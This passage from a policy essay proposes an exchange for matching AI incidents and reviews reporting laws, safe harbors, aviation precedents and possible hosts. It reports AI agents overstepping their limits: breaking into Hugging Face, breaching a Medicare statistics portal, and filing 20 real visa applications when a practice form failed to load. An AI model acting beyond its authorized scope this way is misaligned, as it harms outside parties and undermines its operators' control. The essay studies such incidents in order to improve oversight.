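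A better rule would reward members for answering searches. A company that runs every search it receives and states which logs it covered contributes more than one that files many trivial cases. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests a financial version, in which developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. The deposit would have to depend on a company's revenue, since an amount that worries a startup would mean nothing to OpenAI. Somebody would also have to judge good faith, and could do so by measuring how members respond to planted cases.

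### What companies had to report in late 2026

Governments could require the reports that companies won't volunteer, but most of the existing duties concern catastrophes.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who sees it | Do other developers learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | A "serious incident" involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | Not routinely |
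| California's SB 53 (in force) | A "critical safety incident", in most cases one involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Only through anonymized yearly summaries, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | Essentially the same as in California | State officials | Not case by case |
| White House task force (process still in design) | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents | Federal officials | Undecided |
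| Practices from three US agencies (voluntary) | An agent's uninstructed breach of its limits, or a near miss | The agencies and affected parties | Only if the developer publishes |

Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, compare the reporting deadlines. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. The EU law requires a report "without undue delay", and its voluntary code of practice sets deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. But these deadlines apply only to events that the laws cover, and according to Fischer and Presta, no case of an AI agent breaking out of its limits has clearly met the states' definition.

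The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is the best-known example. California officials said it fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt.

OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, but commentators disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta doubt that the incident meets the Act's definition of a serious incident, since it involved no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights or serious damage to property. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI was obliged to report it but that the duty may not cover future incidents. The European Commission's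 guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they aren't binding.

The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It had gained the power to enforce these rules only on August 2, and it sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is also investigating Anthropic. OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, according to a Commission spokesperson quoted in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company. A cautious lawyer who compared the two cases might well advise a client to wait before reporting.

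But waiting also has drawbacks. When one of OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, the company took a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologized. Google told the public about Gemini's break-ins only after The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

### Twenty visa applications

The White House became involved because of a case much like the false pothole report. Hoefer describes how Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it instead, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The State Department processed none of them. In both cases, part of the exercise broke just before the agent turned to a live website, so an exchange should flag the two as a candidate match. Anthropic told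 the government voluntarily, since no law seems to have required a report.

*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this incident led to the first action by the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new AI task force. The task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and warned that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. It also commissioned a report on AI risks (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force's 120-day clock runs out in mid-February 2027.

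Trump's AI task force grew out of a nonbinding accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed in September. On December 3, the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Auditors could help an exchange by checking whether a member's reports are complete.

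The day after the task force's first meeting, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), that suits matching much better than the state laws do. It counts a significant action by an agent as a "control incident" if the agent wasn't told to take it and it breaches the operator's limits, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance also defines near misses, and according to Hoefer it provides channels for sharing both kinds of event with the agencies.

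The pothole report might qualify, depending on whether one false report is "significant", because the guidance gives unauthorized communication with outside parties as an example. The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused, for instance through instructions hidden on a web page. An engineer often can't rule out an attack until somebody has investigated, so an exchange should accept the case first and let the members classify it later.

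### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI wants governments to require more, and six of its seven recommendations would directly help an exchange. Reporting would cover near misses, and incidents in training, evaluation and internal use as well as in products, which would bring in many cases that cause no public harm. Developers would also have to preserve specified data, which matters because logs may otherwise expire before a second case appears.

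GovAI also asks for more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken in, but OpenAI took several days to discover that the agent was its own. Serious incidents and near misses would require an independent investigation. Developers would have to plan fixes, and somebody would check that they had made them and that the lessons reached the rest of the industry. Neither the EU's rules nor the state laws reliably ensure this, so a developer can comply fully without its competitors learning anything from the incident.

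The brief is less specific about unexplained cases, such as when an engineer has one strange transcript and no lesson to share yet. Mandatory reports could still supply an exchange if the regulator passed on only the behavior, tools and suspected trigger and kept the rest confidential.

### Safe harbor and the objection that it protects negligence

The remaining recommendation is to pilot *safe harbors*, rules that spare companies some legal consequences if they report early and candidly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also favors them, because developers are reluctant to disclose information that may increase their legal exposure.

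The objection is that a company could skip basic precautions, report the resulting failure and escape the penalty. A careful competitor with nothing to report would get no benefit. Fear of liability also gives companies a reason to prevent failures, and in October 2026 the Trump administration was relying on legal liability to enforce AI safety (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

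By November the task force seemed to be looking for gentler methods. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the task force discussed how operators in banking, energy and emergency services could disclose AI-powered attacks without worrying about legal consequences. The article describes no new rule or legal protection. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software vendor Emergent, says the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that report incidents. Even if that account is right, advice to federal agencies doesn't bind state attorneys general or stop private lawsuits.

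The value of a safe harbor depends on how much liability companies already face. Fischer and Presta argue that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break out and hack, because the main US hacking law requires proof that someone intended the unauthorized access. A safe harbor from that law would take little away from the public, but it would also give companies little reason to report. Protection from negligence claims would be more valuable to companies but would take more away from victims.

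The strongest version of the idea would protect the report but still allow punishment for the conduct it describes. A court could not use the report as evidence, but a victim could still sue and demand the original logs and emails. Writing the report would therefore leave the company no worse off. The protection could exclude deliberate concealment, and it could end if a company reported the same failure again after promising to fix it. An exchange should be able to notice such repeats easily.

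### How aviation persuaded pilots to report

Aviation has used a limited safe harbor for about 50 years. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning other airlines.

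The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program the next year, but pilots distrusted an agency that could suspend their licenses. So in 1976 NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots, began collecting the reports with funding from the FAA. NASA's analysts may call a pilot for details. They then remove the pilot's name and return the identification slip to the pilot as proof of the report.

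A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA can still put the violation on record. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years. NASA has received more than two million reports. An essay on the AI Incident Database site credits much of aviation's safety record to the industry's practice of analyzing and archiving past failures.

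An AI exchange could copy the separation between the regulator and the body that receives the reports, as well as the limits on the waiver. Anonymity is harder to copy because only a handful of companies could have produced some AI failures, while there are hundreds of thousands of American pilots. Nobody can put two pilots in touch once NASA has removed their names. To connect its members, an exchange would need to keep a sealed contact address or let them reply anonymously.

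US airlines are a closer precedent for companies. Since 2007, they have pooled flight data and safety reports through a program called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. MITRE holds the data, and the program's rules bar the FAA from using it to punish an airline. Dozens of airlines joined, even though they had much the same worries about competitors and regulators as AI developers do.

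### Five possible hosts

| Host | Existing example | Likely funding | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body | Frontier Model Forum | Dues from large developers | Members already have an agreement to share | Small deployers have no seat |
| Information sharing and analysis center | FS-ISAC, for banks | Fees that depend on a member's size | Companies know the rules | Designed mainly for attacks by outsiders |
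| Government institute | CAISSI in the US, AISI in the UK | Taxes | Can compare reports with its own tests | Members may fear regulators and political pressure |
| Independent nonprofit | MITRE, METR | Grants and contracts | Has no AI product to protect | Depends on its funders and can't compel anyone |
| Federation with none in charge | Matchmaker Exchange | Each node pays its own costs | No central store to steal | Hard to discipline a node that stays silent |

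The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, is the nearest thing to an existing exchange. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agreement covers exploitable flaws, unauthorized access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. In November 2025, the institute found that details of how the agreement was implemented and used were unclear.

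The agreement's focus on national security and public safety would probably exclude a false pothole report. The Frontier Model Forum's scope may be widening, though. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* includes autonomous action and loss of control among the risks that call for timely notification. As far as the public record shows, Anthropic began its search in July 2026 because of OpenAI's public announcement. That is weak evidence against the Forum's channel, because a private warning would not appear in that record.

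An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) serves companies in one industry that face the same attackers. Banks set up one of the first in 1999. Members commonly label what they share with the Traffic Light Protocol, which ranges from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone). An AI exchange could label each part of a record separately, so that all members see the failure signature but only the matched company sees the suspected trigger. AI companies may be less willing to share than banks, because a bank reporting an attack is the victim, but an AI company has no one else to blame when its agent misbehaves without an attacker.

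A government institute could run the exchange without charging fees and compare members' reports with its own test results. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Companies might reasonably wonder who would read the records they submit, and foreign developers would have even more reason to hesitate.

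Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and the task force's chair, may permit industry leaders to create a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues that self-regulation can work but needs the government and other major stakeholders. Such an organization could require its members to join an exchange, which would bring in large developers that see no benefit in joining, but developers would still be judging one another.

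The running costs should not be an obstacle. If the host received 2,000 records a year, spent half an hour checking each, and spent 20 hours on each of 60 candidate matches, the work would take 2,200 hours, slightly more than one full-time job. Security, software and lawyers would add to the cost, but the whole staff might still be small. Members would bear most of the expense, by preserving logs and providing engineers' time.

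Experts seem to think the money would be well spent. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank improvements to AI security. Information and incident sharing came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness, but that category also includes intelligence about attackers, so the ranking doesn't show how they would rate matching failures on its own. Three authors work for Irregular, whose test environment was involved in several of the 2026 incidents.

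The aviation programs suggest that a nonprofit could run the exchange, with government funding and a legal barrier that keeps its records from regulators. It could borrow the sharing rules of an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) and leave the full records with the companies. It couldn't force anyone to join, so it would work best alongside a legal duty to report serious cases.

### What competition law allows

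Members of an exchange would be competitors, and US antitrust law and EU competition law restrict what competitors may agree on or tell one another. Sharing technical facts about a failure usually raises little concern under these laws. But a full record could reveal a delayed launch, an important customer or a feature in development, so members should send such details only to the host, if at all.

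Each member also needs to decide on its own how to respond to a match. If five developers learned that browser tool B had caused failures and agreed to stop buying it, the tool's maker could accuse them of a boycott. The host could avoid this by alerting the maker first and then giving each member the same facts, without recommending what to buy.

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats for security purposes, and protects them from some lawsuits. But the act is due to expire on December 11, 2026, according to EconoTimes. Even if Congress renews it, the exemption would probably not cover reports of an agent that merely ignored a stop command, because that isn't a cyber threat in the usual sense. An exchange could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department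 says whether it currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement, but only a new law would give members firmer protection.

### Organizations without a seat

A forum of large developers would leave out most of the organizations that run AI agents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that New York's law identifies the models it covers by the money and computing power spent on training them. These are poor measures of an agent's risk, which also depends on its autonomy, its tools and where people use it. By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools. About half of the downloaded agents were meant for unconstrained environments.

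Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies and users involved in deployment, partly because developers of open-weight models can't see incidents themselves. They also warn that New York's law gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting, and recommend infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarizes a May meeting of more than 400 people, still lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as an area for future work.

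A ten-person company won't hire a lawyer to negotiate membership of an exchange, but an employee might press a button in its agent software that drafts a minimal record from the log and sends it once the employee has reviewed and approved it. The software vendor could submit these records for all its customers, as a hospital's genetics department submits cases for families who can't query Matchmaker Exchange themselves. This would also hide each customer among thousands of others. But the vendor would have the same conflict of interest as a developer whenever its own tool was the suspected cause, so customers would need a way to report directly to the host.
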